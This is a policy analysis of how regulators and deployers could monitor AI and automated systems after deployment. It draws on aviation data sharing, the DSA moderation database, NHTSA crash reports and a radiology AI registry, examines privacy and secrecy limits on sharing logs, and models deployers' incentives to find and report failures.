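EU law requires airlines to run non-punitive monitoring of flight data from their larger aeroplanes, but sharing the data is voluntary. Data4Safety, a programme run by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), combines flight data with incident reports, air traffic records and weather data.

The agency also uses the platform to cope with the number of written reports. In the presentation *AI and Data 4 Safety*, Powel, EASA's head of safety data management, shows that reports doubled in eight years in the countries the agency covers, while its staff did not. EASA itself received about 18,000 reports in 2024, including follow-ups. It has been developing AI tools that summarise a report, suggest entries for the mandatory fields and propose a risk score. A person then checks the output.

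Powel expects the tools to code reports more consistently than people do, but asks whether they will lose important details. Serious accidents often involve an unusual event or an unusual combination of ordinary ones, and a tool trained on typical reports may put such a case in the most similar common category. An AI regulator would face the same risk if it used a language model to sort reports from thousands of schools.

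### Every moderation decision

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to tell users why they removed or restricted a post, advertisement or product listing. Platforms must also send each explanation, called a "statement of reasons," to a database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. The database is public and machine-readable, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Each statement gives the type of content, the ground for the decision, the dates and whether software was involved, but not the content itself, so nobody can use the database to check whether a decision was right.

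Researchers have used the database to examine how platforms behave, with mixed success. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) examined whether eight social media platforms changed their moderation around the 2024 European elections. It analysed 1.58 billion statements and found sudden spikes but no general shift. On 10 May, for example, TikTok suspended a large number of accounts as "outside" the scope of its service, a category too vague to show whether the suspensions were related to the election.

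The researchers had 1.58 billion records but could confidently link only one of the five spikes they examined to the election. That spike came in September, when LinkedIn acted on a batch of comments and labelled them with a specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections. The other records used generic values or left optional fields empty, so they lacked the information the researchers needed to link the other spikes to the election.

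Platforms must also publish periodic reports with totals, which can be used to check the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two sources for the second half of 2025. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their own rules, and its two columns should match.

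| Platform | Database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

YouTube's report contained about 175 times as many actions on ordinary content as the database did. For Snapchat's actions that followed a notice of illegal content, the database had the higher count, with 1,755,538 compared with 2,961 in Snapchat's report.

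Platforms also sent statements late, although the law requires them "without undue delay". X sent almost none for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 30.9 days. TikTok sent none on 36 days and had a median delay of 17.6 days. An authority watching for a sudden change would have mistaken these gaps for a fall in moderation.

Some entries were implausible or uninformative. X reported that almost none of its decisions involved automation, yet dated them to the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. Pinterest classified every item as "other" and described 99.7% of them as a "Pin", its word for any post.

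These choices could help a platform seem careful, but they do not prove that it meant to mislead. X's reports were among the best of the eight, but its database entries were the worst, and Trujillo and colleagues think this may be because separate teams produced them. The effect on people who rely on the data is the same whether or not a platform meant to mislead.

An organisation can report a true figure that makes its system look better than it is. Facebook reported that its automated moderation had an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%, meaning that it caught about half of the content it should have. Both figures can be true if most posts are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, and the software catches 520 of them and wrongly flags 22 others. That is 502 errors in a million decisions, so its accuracy rounds to 100%. A provider could likewise make a deterioration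 alert look excellent by reporting its accuracy, since most patients do not deteriorate.

Platforms' user numbers, which could serve as the denominator when calculating rates, are unreliable too. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, but Trujillo and colleagues could find at most 28.5 million possible users there, including residents, businesses and foreign tourists.

The totals also do not form a dependable trend. Figures from Shahi and colleagues suggest that Instagram filed about 38 million statements a month between March and October 2024, and *From Reports to Reality* (2025) found over 32 million in May 2025. In the second half of 2025, the average was about 9 million a month. Instagram may have moderated far less or changed which actions it recorded.

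The Commission has tried to fix some of these problems. Since 1 July 2025, platforms have had to use standard templates for their reports, and the Commission adjusted the database to match. All eight platforms still broke some of the instructions. For instance, the templates require accuracy figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, and only Facebook and Instagram covered them all. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that the Commission define terms such as "automated" more precisely, make more database fields mandatory and have software check each report before publication. Those checks would catch a missing language code but not a false entry in the correct format.

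Outsiders can at least see the database's faults, because it is public. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) examined it within months of its launch, and others have done the same since. Nobody outside ASIAS can test airlines' data in this way.

### Cars that report their own crashes

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required named companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving under certain conditions. A "Level 2" driver assistance system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. A crash may be reportable if either system was in use during the 30 seconds before it.

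The current version, the third amendment, took effect in June 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian or cyclist is hit. For automated driving systems, they must also report within five days any crash after which a vehicle needs towing, and report many minor crashes monthly. NHTSA publishes the reports but lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in its intended conditions, and the description of the crash. An outsider may therefore be unable to compare a system before and after an update.

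A company can report only the crashes it knows about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one whose cars do not. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, so if a car sends no data, its manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner calls. Even then, the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. Telemetry is also incomplete, since it can show at once that an airbag went off but not whether anyone was hurt.

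Error counts are biased against providers that can see more of their systems' mistakes. If two essay graders were equally inaccurate, but one ran on its provider's servers and the other on schools' own computers, only the first provider could see each mark that a teacher corrected, so it would record more errors. An authority that punished it for the higher count would give providers a reason to collect less data.

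Companies also have to classify the system, and some have wrongly reported Level 2 systems as automated driving, or automated driving as Level 2. NHTSA is still working with them to correct these errors.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA refused requests to add total mileage and near misses to the order's reporting requirements. It described the order as an early warning of possible defects, which was never meant to support fair comparisons between companies, and noted that it can request mileage during an investigation. It also rejected independent verification, which would delay reports and add to their cost. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking a company about two hours. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, so it may reconsider these decisions.

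This is a reasonable defence of the order for its stated purpose, since an investigator can tell that a car drove into a parked fire engine without knowing the fleet's mileage. But nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports without that mileage.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, tried to calculate crash rates. Its researchers first had to discard roughly a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, had happened off public roads or were not really crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Comparing the rest with human drivers' crashes was also difficult, because people seldom report a scraped bumper. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, the researchers judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% to the police (Carrier Management, 2026).

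Waymo is the only large robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage, so it was the only one whose crash rate could be calculated. Its cars had 64 crashes of the type studied in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents the lower rate as good news about the cars, but also concludes that the federal monitoring system needs improvement.

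Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than Waymo would expect of human drivers, or 841 fewer (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). Those two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. The result is consistent with the IIHS figure of 68%, which covers fewer miles and includes crashes without injuries.

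Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it. The crashes are in NHTSA's public files, and IIHS reached a similar conclusion with its own method. The mileage is harder to verify because it comes from Waymo.

Waymo (2025) also found that it could not use the federal data unchanged. It stopped relying on the field for the most severe injury and had people read the cases, so that it could include injuries of unknown severity mentioned only in the description. This change could only add injuries to Waymo's total. In a separate breakdown, Waymo estimated that 45% of its reported crashes changed the vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. A count of all crashes would give these the same weight as serious collisions.

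### A registry for radiology AI

Assess-AI is the closest of these programmes to a shared AI log. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional association, launched it in November 2024 to monitor AI tools that look for problems such as bleeding in the brain or a collapsed lung. For each scan, the registry collects the AI's result, information about the patient and the examination, and findings from the radiologist's report. According to ACR's *Assess-AI*, it also tracks the scanner, the imaging protocol and the software version. A hospital can see how often its AI agrees with its radiologists, review the cases where they disagree and compare its agreement rate with those of similar hospitals.

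These are most of the fields an investigator would want. The registry also collects scans on which the AI worked normally, so it can be used to calculate failure rates. If agreement fell at one hospital after it bought a new scanner but stayed the same elsewhere, the hospital would have good reason to investigate the scanner.

Radiologists write their reports as text, so a commercial language model extracts the findings. According to ACR, only the college, not the model's developer, can access the data from these reports. The extraction introduces errors. Suppose the AI and the radiologists truly disagree on 200 of 10,000 scans, and the language model misreads 2% of the reports at random. The registry would show about 392 disagreements, half of them false. Staff who reviewed the cases would soon notice the false disagreements, but someone who saw only the national average would not.

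Agreement between the AI and the radiologist can also overstate the AI's accuracy. If both miss a small bleed, the registry records a success. A radiologist who has already seen the AI's result may be more inclined to agree with it, just as doctors' responses to a sepsis alert can make the alert look correct.

The registry is still small. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were joining. The registry appears to have published no findings about any product so far, and regulators have no evident role in it. It shows that hospitals can send such data in a common format, at least when they have chosen to take part and get something in return.

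### What changes when the records are routine

These data streams have some of the same weaknesses as event reports. NHTSA still depends on companies learning of crashes, receives duplicate reports and lacks a denominator for calculating crash rates. Voluntary programmes still attract organisations with the staff and equipment to take part. People still have to read individual cases, as Waymo did with injuries.

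The volume of data is a new difficulty. Eight platforms sent the DSA database 630 million statements in six months, and reading one every second without a break would take 20 years. Analysts therefore have to work with the coded fields, and careful reading can't clarify a vague code. By contrast, an FDA official could telephone a hospital to ask what the writer of a MedSun report meant.

A bad classification also has a larger effect. A hospital that wrongly decides an injury is not reportable omits one case, whereas a platform builds such a decision into software that applies it to millions of records. In the essay grader's log, the provider might count an "override" only when a teacher changes a mark by a full grade. If teachers at the school changed 60 of 300 marks but only 12 by that much, the override rate would be 4% under the provider's definition and 20% if every change counted.

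Higgins proposes an AI counterpart to aviation's data sharing, in which companies, regulators and academics would pool users' reports with data that AI systems generate. But most AI logs, unlike flight data, don't show on their own whether something went wrong. An expert can tell from speed and altitude alone that an approach was dangerous, even if the aircraft landed safely, whereas a log of exam marks does not show which marks are unfair. Of these programmes, Assess-AI comes nearest to dealing with this problem, because it attaches a second opinion to each result.

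## Does privacy and secrecy law allow deployers to share their records?

Adding the outcome to a log entry makes it more useful to an investigator but also more private. "Score 7 at 03:11" reveals little about anyone, but adding "died in intensive care at 09:40" makes the entry medical information about a patient. EU law lets a deployer give such records to an authority that requests them in an investigation. The legal basis for sending them to the provider is weaker, and an authority that wanted to receive personal records regularly would probably need new legislation.

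The main constraint is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the GDPR intact apart from two special rules. One of these, in Article 4a, permits the use of sensitive data for bias checks. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the AI Act as a product safety law and the GDPR as a law of individual rights, and finds some tension between them. For example, an authority needs many pupils' marks to test an essay grader, but the school must justify how it uses each pupil's data.

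### Whose data is in the log?

Personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. In a 2017 case brought by Peter Nowak, the EU Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are both the candidate's personal data. A grader's proposed mark is presumably the candidate's personal data too. Replacing names with numbers doesn't change this, because the school can still match the numbers to the names.

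The log also contains information about other people. It may show how quickly a teacher confirmed 30 marks or which nurse ignored a page, and a pupil's essay in the log may describe a parent's illness. Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, made a similar point about search logs that Google's parent company has to share with competitors. Anonymising the person who typed a query does not anonymise the people named in it, and the GDPR still protects them.

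### Legal basis, purpose, sensitive data and retention

Once a record is personal data, the deployer has to answer several more questions before using it to check the software.

| Question | School | Clinic | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual legal basis | Public task | Public task, or legitimate interests if private | Legitimate interests |
| Does checking the software fit the original purpose? | Probably | Probably | Probably |
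| Sensitive data? | Sometimes, such as a disability | Almost always | Sometimes, such as disability or ethnic origin |
| How long may it be kept? | At least until appeals end | Years for the patient's file, perhaps less for the log | Often only months for rejected applicants |

The school sets exams as a public task under national law, so it doesn't need pupils' consent. Consent would be a poor basis anyway, because a pupil cannot easily refuse a school, and pupils whose families did refuse would be missing from the error rate. The GDPR says that children merit specific protection, which makes it harder to justify sending whole essays when a count would be enough. A private firm has to weigh its own interest in checking its CV tool against the applicants' interests.

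To decide whether a new use fits the original purpose, the deployer considers how closely the two are linked, the context, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for people and any safeguards. Pupils hand in essays to have them marked, so checking whether a grader marks fairly is close to the original purpose. Training the provider's next model on the essays is much further from it. A provider that receives the essays for monitoring may want to do both, so the school's contract should separate the two uses.

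Health data needs a second justification under the GDPR. One covers treating patients and managing their care. Another covers ensuring the quality and safety of health care and medical devices, but it applies only if EU or national law provides for the use and protects the patients. Device law already contains duties of this kind, which makes it easier for a clinic to rely on this justification.

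The GDPR sets no fixed retention period but allows storage only for as long as the purpose requires. This can override the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. German firms commonly delete rejected applicants' files after about six months, because an applicant normally has only two months to claim discrimination. The firm has therefore deleted the data on rejected applicants by the time it appraises the people it hired. It could avoid part of this problem by calculating each group's shortlisting rate before it deletes the files, then keeping only the totals.

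### Sending records to the provider

A provider that hosts the software often acts as the deployer's "processor", handling personal data only on the deployer's instructions. If it also uses the deployer's logs for its own post-market monitoring, it needs a separate legal basis, because it has chosen that purpose itself. Its duty under Article 72 of the AI Act to collect and analyse performance data probably provides one.

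The deployer's legal basis for sharing personal data is weaker. Article 26(5) requires it to inform the provider "where relevant", but under the GDPR a law that justifies the use of personal data should be clear and predictable. The school can report, without naming anyone, that teachers raised 12 of 300 marks, and its data protection officer could reasonably refuse to send the 12 essays as well. This matters less if the provider already has the essays on its servers, because the school then needs to send only the 12 essay numbers.

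### Giving records to an authority

A request from a market surveillance authority is the simplest case. The deployer must cooperate, and the GDPR allows it to share personal data when a legal obligation requires it. But under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers, and they must delete the data once they no longer need it.

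Regular reporting fits these rules badly. The GDPR gives special treatment to authorities that receive data for "a particular inquiry". Under its recitals, their requests should be reasoned and occasional and should not cover an entire filing system. A monthly copy of every school's log would be neither occasional nor limited, and an authority that had to delete data after each inquiry could not easily build a baseline over several years.

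In 2022, the EU Court ruled on a Latvian tax authority's demand for monthly data on car advertisements from a classifieds website. It held that the GDPR applied to the demand but did not forbid it, provided that the data were necessary for a specific purpose and the collection lasted no longer than strictly necessary. An AI authority could cite this case to defend an annual request to every school that uses a particular AI grader. The request would be easier to defend if a law specified the fields, the purpose, the retention period and who could see the data.

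| Transfer | Support in the AI Act | Is new law needed? |
|---|---|---|
| To the provider | Articles 26(5) and 72, in vague terms | Not for notices of risks and serious incidents, but it would help for outcome data |
| To an authority on request | Article 26(12) and the powers to check products | No |
| To an authority routinely | None for the school, clinic or firm | Yes for a general duty, and probably for any regular supply of personal data |

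Health care already has part of such a law. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, will let public bodies apply to use health records to check the safety of care and medical devices. Applicants will analyse the data in a secure system and take away only anonymous results. Most of those rules apply from March 2029. No similar law covers records held by schools or employers.

### EDPS v SRB

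In September 2025 the EU Court clarified when coded records count as personal data. The case arose from the 2017 failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. Several commenters complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed.

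A lower court annulled the supervisor's decision, and the Court of Justice set that judgment aside, as Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (2025) records. It decided three points that matter here:

- A person's opinions relate to that person, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025).
- Pseudonymised data may be personal for one organisation and not for another. The answer depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, as Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains.
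- The sender has to tell people who will receive their data even if the data would not be personal for the recipient. De Bandt's *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of ‘personal data’* stresses this limit on the ruling.

The Court was applying the separate data protection law for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that this law and the GDPR define personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way, so the ruling also guides schools, clinics and firms.

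If the school sends an authority coded marks and keeps the list of names, the marks are still personal data for the school, which needs a legal basis for sending them. It is less clear whether they are personal data for the authority. Deloitte had no way to obtain the SRB's key, but a market surveillance authority may be able to order the school to hand over its list. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the EU Court treated a legal way to obtain the missing information as a means of identification. By that reasoning, coded records would often still be personal data when a regulator holds them.

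The Court also said in *Breyer* that a means of identifying someone does not count if the law prohibits it. A new reporting law could therefore forbid the authority to ask for names except in a formal investigation. That might put the authority's routine data outside the GDPR, though no court has ruled on this. The ban would not help with data that identify someone without a key. For example, an essay about leaving Aleppo with a grandmother may identify its author to anyone who knows the school.

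A school that expects to supply records regularly should therefore say so in the privacy notice it gives pupils before the exam. It does not need to predict every investigation, because the GDPR does not count an authority conducting a particular inquiry as a "recipient".

### The GDPR may change

Official guidance on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together is late. The EDPB announced in *109th Plenary meeting* (2025) that it was writing joint guidelines with the Commission's AI Office. Bertuzzi reported in March, in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* (2026), that the guidelines would include practical examples and would not wait for changes to the law. In June, the privacy professionals' association IAPP expected a draft soon and perhaps a final version by the end of the year (*A view from Brussels*, 2026). The two bodies do not appear to have published a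 draft by early December.

The EU is also considering amending the GDPR through a bill called the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information one party could use to identify a person would not automatically be personal data for everyone. The proposal would also have let the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stopped being personal. Data protection authorities objected that such a decision would change the scope of the GDPR, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

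The member states rejected the new definition. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes an April compromise text that instead called for an EDPB opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents outsiders from identifying people. That opinion would not bind anyone directly, but an AI authority could use it to decide how to handle coded school records. The April text would also have made processors responsible for data protection by design, so a provider that hosts a grader would have had to limit what its log collects by default.

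The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that the position keeps the present definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, and that negotiations can start once the European Parliament has its own position. The bill was still in the legislative process on 3 December, according to Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. For now, deployers have to work with the existing GDPR and the SRB ruling.

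Pliauškaitė also describes another bill, which the Parliament adopted in November, that would exempt companies with up to 1,000 employees from documenting how they process personal data unless the processing is likely to be high-risk. That documentation lists what data a firm holds and who receives it, so it could help an investigator find the relevant logs. AI screening of job applicants is probably high-risk, in which case the firm would still have to document that processing.

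### Medical secrecy, workers and trade secrets

A transfer that satisfies the GDPR can still break other rules. In Germany, a doctor who reveals a patient's secret without authority can go to prison for up to a year. The law lets doctors share what is necessary with people who assist them, which can include a software provider. An authority that checks products is not assisting in the patient's care, so to share a secret with it, the doctor needs the patient's consent or a law that requires or permits the disclosure. Article 26(5) of the AI Act is arguably such a law, because it requires a clinic to report serious incidents, but the clinic can usually do that without naming the patient.

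Staff have rights over the same records. Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, and Article 2(11) preserves national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better. In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, must agree to technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance, such as a system that logs how long each nurse takes to answer a page. The council might agree only if managers see just the totals for each ward, and the clinic would then have to ask the council again before giving an investigator individual response times.

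Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than contracts may suggest. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, a disclosure is lawful if EU or national law requires or allows it. A confidentiality clause therefore shouldn't stop a school from sending a mandatory notice or answering an authority's request, even if the provider claims that its grader's error rates or scoring instructions are secret. Article 25(5) of the AI Act expressly protects trade secrets when one provider has to help another, but Article 26 contains no such reservation for deployers. A school takes a greater risk when it volunteers data that no law requires it to share, because it might have to show that it was exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. That is difficult if its only evidence is a suspicious pattern.

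Article 78 also requires authorities to protect business secrets and source code and to have adequate cybersecurity. This should make providers and deployers more willing to hand over records, but it limits what one deployer can learn from another's records. An authority could probably tell every school that version 4.1 of a grader has a problem with second-language essays, but it could not freely pass on the provider's technical explanation.

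### HIPAA and FERPA

US law treats hospitals and schools very differently. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, normally restricts what a hospital may do with patients' records, but its privacy rule has an exception for FDA-regulated products. A hospital may give patient information to the company responsible for such a product, without the patient's authorisation, for purposes related to the product's quality, safety or effectiveness. The rule expressly covers adverse events, recalls and surveillance after sale. The hospital may also report to the FDA, which counts as a public health authority. In either case it should normally send only the minimum information necessary.

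An American clinic could therefore send the manufacturer of its deterioration alert the scores, treatments and outcomes of patients whom the alert missed. The exception permits this sharing but does not require it, and stricter state laws may still apply. It also covers only products under the FDA's jurisdiction, so it would not cover prediction software that falls outside the legal definition of a medical device.

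FERPA, the federal student privacy law, has no exception for product safety. A school generally needs written consent to disclose identifiable education records, either from a parent or, once the student is 18, from the student. Without consent, it may share records with a contractor that works for the school under its direct control, which could include the grader's provider. The contractor may use them only for the purpose the school shared them for. State and federal education authorities may also see records to audit or evaluate education programmes.

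An education department might be able to use that last exception to study an AI grader. A consumer protection agency that suspected a defect would probably need a subpoena, and the school would usually have to try to notify parents before complying. The school could share properly de-identified data with anyone. American law explicitly lets hospitals share evidence about a faulty product, but schools have to rely on rules that Congress wrote for other purposes.

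### Gaggle and the ChatGPT logs

Two American cases show how records can reach people who were never meant to see them. Vancouver Public Schools, a district in Washington state, used Gaggle, a product that scans what pupils write on school accounts for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. Reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the district for public records about the technology. In March 2025 they reported that the district had accidentally given them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. In some, pupils had written about depression, suicide and eating disorders. Anyone with the link could open Gaggle's screenshots without a password, and the company later began requiring a login after 72 hours.

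The reporters wanted to examine the software, and the evidence of what it flagged was pupils' private writing. If a regulator collected such files from hundreds of schools, one careless reply to a records request could expose all of them. Article 78 forbids European authorities to disclose confidential material, but they could still release it by accident.

The second case is the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI said the order did not affect its Enterprise and Edu services, so it covered a teacher's personal account but not a school's Edu account. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details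 removed, and a more senior judge upheld this order in January 2026.

None of those users was a party to the lawsuit. A provider or school that keeps detailed logs for a safety regulator creates records that a parent, a competitor or a dismissed teacher might later demand in court. European courts usually order less disclosure than American ones, but they can also order companies to hand over such records. In a 2023 case from Sweden, a customer in a dispute over a building contract demanded a register of workers' hours that tax law required the builder to keep. The EU Court held that the GDPR did not rule out disclosure, but that the national court had to weigh the workers' interests and limit the disclosure to what was necessary.

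### Counts and local queries

Deployers can avoid many of these problems by sending less data. The simplest option is to send only counts, such as 300 essays by second-language pupils and 12 marks raised by a full grade. The school still processes personal data to produce the counts, but they are often anonymous.

Small counts are an exception. If only one pupil in a year group arrived from abroad recently, "one mark raised among recent arrivals" describes an identifiable person. Statistical agencies often withhold counts below a threshold such as five for this reason, but doing so here would hide most rare failures. If 300 clinics had 60 alert failures between them, almost every clinic would have fewer than five, and the reported national total would be close to zero.

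Schools could also run a Sentinel-style query on their own files, once those files share a format, and return the totals. Someone must still check the totals, because they can reveal an individual pupil's mark. If only one pupil joined in March, a person who compares the totals for "all pupils" and "all pupils except those who joined in March" may learn that pupil's mark.

Litigants and investigators may also refuse to rely on the other side's search. OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones, but the court ordered it to produce the whole sample.

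### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person by adding random noise to a result. The formal condition compares two data sets that are identical except that one includes a particular pupil. For every possible output:

P(output with the pupil) ≤ e^ε × P(output without the pupil)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no output can be more than 1.65 times as likely with the pupil's data as without it. Someone who sees the result can therefore infer little about whether the pupil's data was included.

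Analysts often draw the noise for a count from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. If one pupil can change the count by at most 1, the scale of the noise is 1 ÷ ε = 2, and its standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8. If a school has three bad marks, the published figure will lie between −3 and 9 about 95% of the time, so a reader can't tell whether the school had none or six. With the same noise, a national count of 3,000 will usually lie between 2,994 and 3,006.

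The result depends heavily on who adds the noise. If each school adds noise to its count before sending it, nobody outside the school sees the true number, but the errors accumulate.

| Count | True total | Standard deviation of the noise | As a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One school | 3 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 1,000 schools, noise added once to the total | 3,000 | 2.8 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 schools, each adding noise | 3,000 | 89 | 3% |
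| 300 clinics, noise added once to the total | 60 | 2.8 | 5% |
| 300 clinics, each adding noise | 60 | 49 | 82% |

Adding noise at each deployer is tolerable for common errors but makes counts of rare ones unreliable. To add noise only once, the clinics need either an organisation they trust with the true counts or a cryptographic method that reveals only their sum. Noise can also make a clinic's count negative, and clinics have to report those counts unchanged. If each clinic rounded negative counts up to zero, the 300 clinics would report about 340 failures on average instead of 60.

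Repeated reporting weakens the protection. If the same pupil could appear in 12 monthly counts, each published at ε = 0.5, the guarantee for the year is only ε = 6, and an output could be about 400 times as likely with the pupil's data as without it. If a pupil can contribute four essays to one count, that count also needs four times as much noise for the same protection. An authority therefore has to decide in advance how many questions it will ask, which is awkward when it is looking for faults nobody has predicted.

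None of these methods automatically takes data outside the GDPR. Sidhu and colleagues note that logs still raise privacy concerns after organisations pseudonymise or aggregate them, because of research on attacks that re-identify people. Talus similarly warned that the measures for sharing search data might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances.

### What investigators lose without the text

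Counts can show that something is wrong but often can't show what. If the school reports that teachers raised 12 marks but doesn't share the essays, the authority can't tell whether the grader misread unidiomatic English, penalised an unfamiliar topic or followed a teacher's private marking instructions. It also can't tell whether the grader was right and the teachers were too generous.

The loss is worst when the system's output is itself text. A deterioration alert produces a number, so an investigator can learn a lot from scores, times and outcomes. But if a system drafts a clinical note that invents an allergy, an investigator can't see the error in a table of dates and version numbers. Free text may also help explain what happened, such as a nurse's remark about another emergency on the ward.

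Redaction software can preserve some of this evidence by replacing names and addresses and leaving the rest, but it will miss some identifying details and may remove details the investigator needs. If it deletes every reference to a pupil's country and first language, the investigator can no longer check whether they affected the grade. An authority that has found a suspicious count can instead use its existing powers to request the 12 essays and a comparison sample from the school, provided the school has not deleted them.

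## Why would a deployer look for failures and report them?

A school that may lawfully share its records can still choose not to, and it can avoid having anything to share by never checking the grader's marks. The AI Act's duties to notify begin when a deployer identifies a serious incident or has reason to think that a system may present a risk. A deployer that never looks for failures will seldom reach that point.

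### The decision to report

Suppose a firm discovers that its CV tool ranks disabled applicants too low. If it thinks only about money, it will report the failure when:

q × P > C + L + U

Here q is the chance that an authority discovers and penalises silence, P is the penalty, C is the cost of preparing the report, L is the added liability the firm expects from reporting, and U is the cost of doing without the tool. The firm expects this liability because rejected applicants might use the report to sue.

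With a 2% chance of a €200,000 penalty, not reporting costs the firm €4,000 on average. Reporting costs €3,000 in work and adds €5,000 in expected liability, so it costs twice as much even before counting any lost use. The table shows the effect of two reforms: a form that costs €500 to complete, and a law that prevents anyone from using the report against the firm.

| | No reform | Short form | Legal protection | Both |
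|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the report | €3,000 | €500 | €3,000 | €500 |
| Added liability | €5,000 | €5,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Total cost of reporting | €8,000 | €5,500 | €3,000 | €500 |
| Expected penalty for silence | €4,000 | €4,000 | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Silence | Silence | Report | Report |

On these figures, legal protection is enough by itself to make reporting cheaper than silence, but the short form is not. An authority could also inspect more often, since even without any reform, reporting becomes cheaper once the chance of a penalty passes 4%. But if the firm had to suspend the tool and spend €5,000 on screening by hand, silence would be cheaper in every column.

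### The decision to look

A firm that has not yet checked its tool faces an earlier calculation. Say a check costs €1,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a failure, and that fixing the failure early is worth €12,000 to the firm in better hiring and avoided claims. Once the firm knows about the failure, it also bears the cost of either reporting it or staying silent, and will choose whichever is cheaper. The expected gain from looking is:

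0.1 × (€12,000 − cost of the cheaper choice) − €1,000

Without reform, staying silent about a failure costs the firm €4,000, which is less than reporting it would cost, and the firm loses €200 on average by looking for failures. With both reforms, reporting becomes the cheaper choice at €500, and the firm gains €150 on average by looking.

Tougher enforcement discourages firms from looking for failures, even though it encourages them to report the ones they know about. If the chance of a penalty rises from 2% to 10%, the expected cost of staying silent is €20,000, so a firm that knows about a failure will report it at a cost of €8,000. But a firm that has not looked for failures now expects to lose €600 by looking.

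This result assumes that a deployer loses nothing by not knowing about failures. Article 26(5) of the Act requires deployers to monitor their systems, so an authority could in principle penalise a firm that never checked, and on these numbers an expected penalty of more than €600 would make looking worthwhile. But the breach would be hard to prove because the Act does not specify how much monitoring is enough. Courts can also hold an organisation responsible for dangers that a careful one would have found, though negligence is usually easier to prove against a clinic whose own files show that it knew the pages came late.

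### What the model leaves out

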